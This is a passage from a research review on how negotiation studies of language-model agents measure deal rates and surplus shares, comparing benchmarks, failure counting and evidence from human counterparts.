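Suppose a buyer handles 100 negotiations, and 65 of them allow a worthwhile deal. It closes 52 of those 65, with an average surplus share of 79%, and refuses a deal in the 35 that don't. Its deal rate is 80% if the 35 are excluded and 52% if they are included. Counting negotiations without a deal as zero, its average share is 79% over the 52 deals, 63% over the 65 negotiations and 41% over all 100. If one study reported the 79% and another the 41%, a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that the buyers differed in skill.

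The surplus shares in both April studies, like the 79%, leave out failed negotiations, while PPDPP's and TRIP's sale-to-list ratios count them as zero. Even without the zeros, those ratios can't be converted into surplus shares, because the Craigslist negotiations they come from have no true reservation prices.

Even two surplus shares may not be comparable, because researchers set the hidden limits by different rules. Liu and colleagues take the lowest past price as the seller's cost, so a buyer with a $56 budget who pays $30 for a cologne gets 79% of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues draw the seller's limit from between 60% and 90% of that price, and with a limit in the middle of their range, the same buyer would get 67%. For Craigslist items, which have no price history, they assume that the lowest past price was half the posted one.

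Studies also count failures differently. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), which tests ways for agents from different organisations to communicate, treats an impasse as correct if no feasible deal existed and as a search failure otherwise. Turn limits also matter. In one of that study's conditions, 106 of 119 negotiations between one pair of models ended at the limit, while none of the 118 between another pair did. A longer limit might change the first pair's deal rate but would not change the second's.

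Software may miss an agreement written in free text. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) measured a deal rate of 90% in 30 negotiations by a small Llama model. The researchers read the three apparent failures and found that two were agreements, so the true rate was about 97%. In one of the two, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. This seven-point gap is larger than the fall that the PPDPP paper attributed to reinforcement learning.

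Most of these problems would disappear if each study published, for every negotiation, both limits, the final price and the reason it ended. Other researchers could then calculate whichever measure they needed.

### When a deal rate is too low

A deal rate needs a benchmark, because failing to reach a deal is sometimes correct, and the risk of failure may sometimes be worth taking. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a benchmark from game theory. A supplier makes an item for $30, and a retailer sells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or 40. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers. In equilibrium, the two sides close every deal within two rounds.

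Nine untrained models closed 98.9% of deals in the main experiment and reached 95.4% of the maximum joint profit. Failed deals accounted for 1.1 of the missing 4.6 points, loss-making deals for 0.6 and poor contract terms for 2.9. Closing every deal would therefore have recovered only about a quarter of the shortfall.

A high deal rate can also include deals that one side should have refused. The weakest group of models reached a deal in 96.8% of negotiations, but 19.2% of their negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The strongest group reached a deal every time and accepted no such contracts. The deal rate also doesn't measure delay, which can make an agreement worth less. The models took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 at equilibrium.

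The benchmark also covers the terms of a deal. When the buyer has much more to lose from delay than the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% of the profit, but models playing the buyer got 40%. When the seller had much more to lose, they got 71% instead of the equilibrium's 91%. Untrained models split the gains more evenly than self-interested players would, which makes them questionable practice partners for learning how far a counterpart can be pushed.

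A benchmark of 100% would be wrong for Bergemann and colleagues' market, where the two sides' possible limits overlap. A simple calculation gives a better one for sellers. Whenever a deal is possible there, the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between the seller's limit s and the top of the buyer's range, B. Suppose the seller knows B and names a single price, which the buyer accepts if it can afford to. If the price is a fraction x of the way from s to B, then:

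- deal rate = 1 − x
- seller's expected share = x × ln(1/x)

The expected share is highest when x is 1/e, or about 0.37. The seller then closes 63% of worthwhile deals and takes 58% of the surplus in those it closes, which averages 37% across all worthwhile deals. For the Dyson hair dryer, a seller with a limit of $280 would ask for about $338.

After imitation, the 14B seller also took 58% of the surplus in its deals with GPT-4.1, but it closed a deal in only 49% of negotiations. A single well-chosen price would have closed more deals on the same terms, so its deal rate was too low. The 8B seller closed 70% of its negotiations and took 61% of the surplus in those deals, better than any single price could achieve, and its lost deals look more defensible. Reinforcement learning then raised its deal rate to 78% but cut its expected share of the surplus across all negotiations from 43% to 25%.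 The comparison with a single price is rough because a seller sees only the item's past prices, and GPT-4.1 may refuse a price it could afford.

When several items are at stake, agents can also be compared by joint score. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Deal or No Deal, untrained GLM-5.2 closed 84.4% of its negotiations with DeepSeek, and its deals reached 94% of the best joint total. Their jointly trained agent 0 closed 98.4%, but its deals reached only 87%. GLM's deals divided the items better, but because it closed fewer of them, it reached only 80% of the best total over all negotiations, compared with 86% for agent 0.

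### Recent evidence from people

People bargaining with each other often settle near the middle of the possible range. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), they agreed on about $230,000, the midpoint, even when they could exchange only offers. Negotiations between copies of GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o mini closed at $225,000, the bottom of the range, which left the seller with no gain. A buyer model trained against such sellers would learn to make demands that few people would accept.

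Fewer experiments put a person and a language model on opposite sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes one by Chen and Huang (2026), in which human retailers bargained with language-model suppliers. The suppliers reproduced many patterns seen between people, but behaved stably only after being told a minimum profit. This suggests that they were prompted rather than trained to bargain with reinforcement learning. The same review cites Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found that language models agree more readily than people do, which may increase the number of deals but make the split less equal.

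In other experiments, people have a stake in the outcome but don't bargain themselves. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents representing employees traded the employees' real belongings with each other, and the more capable agents sold for more and paid less when buying. Because agents do the bargaining, such experiments can't show when a person would walk away from a deal.

FishBargain has bargained with real users of Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, but it combines prompted components and doesn't change the model's weights. Fliggy's hotel negotiator was trained with reinforcement learning, but on replies to existing conversations, so its success with real hotels doesn't show that training against a simulated counterpart prepares an agent to negotiate with people.

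The closest evidence on whether people would deal with the same agent again is still the 2023 ratings, in which people liked the selfish agents less even when they themselves scored well. A more direct test would let participants choose whether to face the same agent a second time, and pay them for their profits in both rounds. Liu and colleagues' buyer would be a good agent to test, because its $30 offer for the cologne leaves the seller 21% of the surplus, well short of the half that people in *LLM Rationalis?* usually got from each other.
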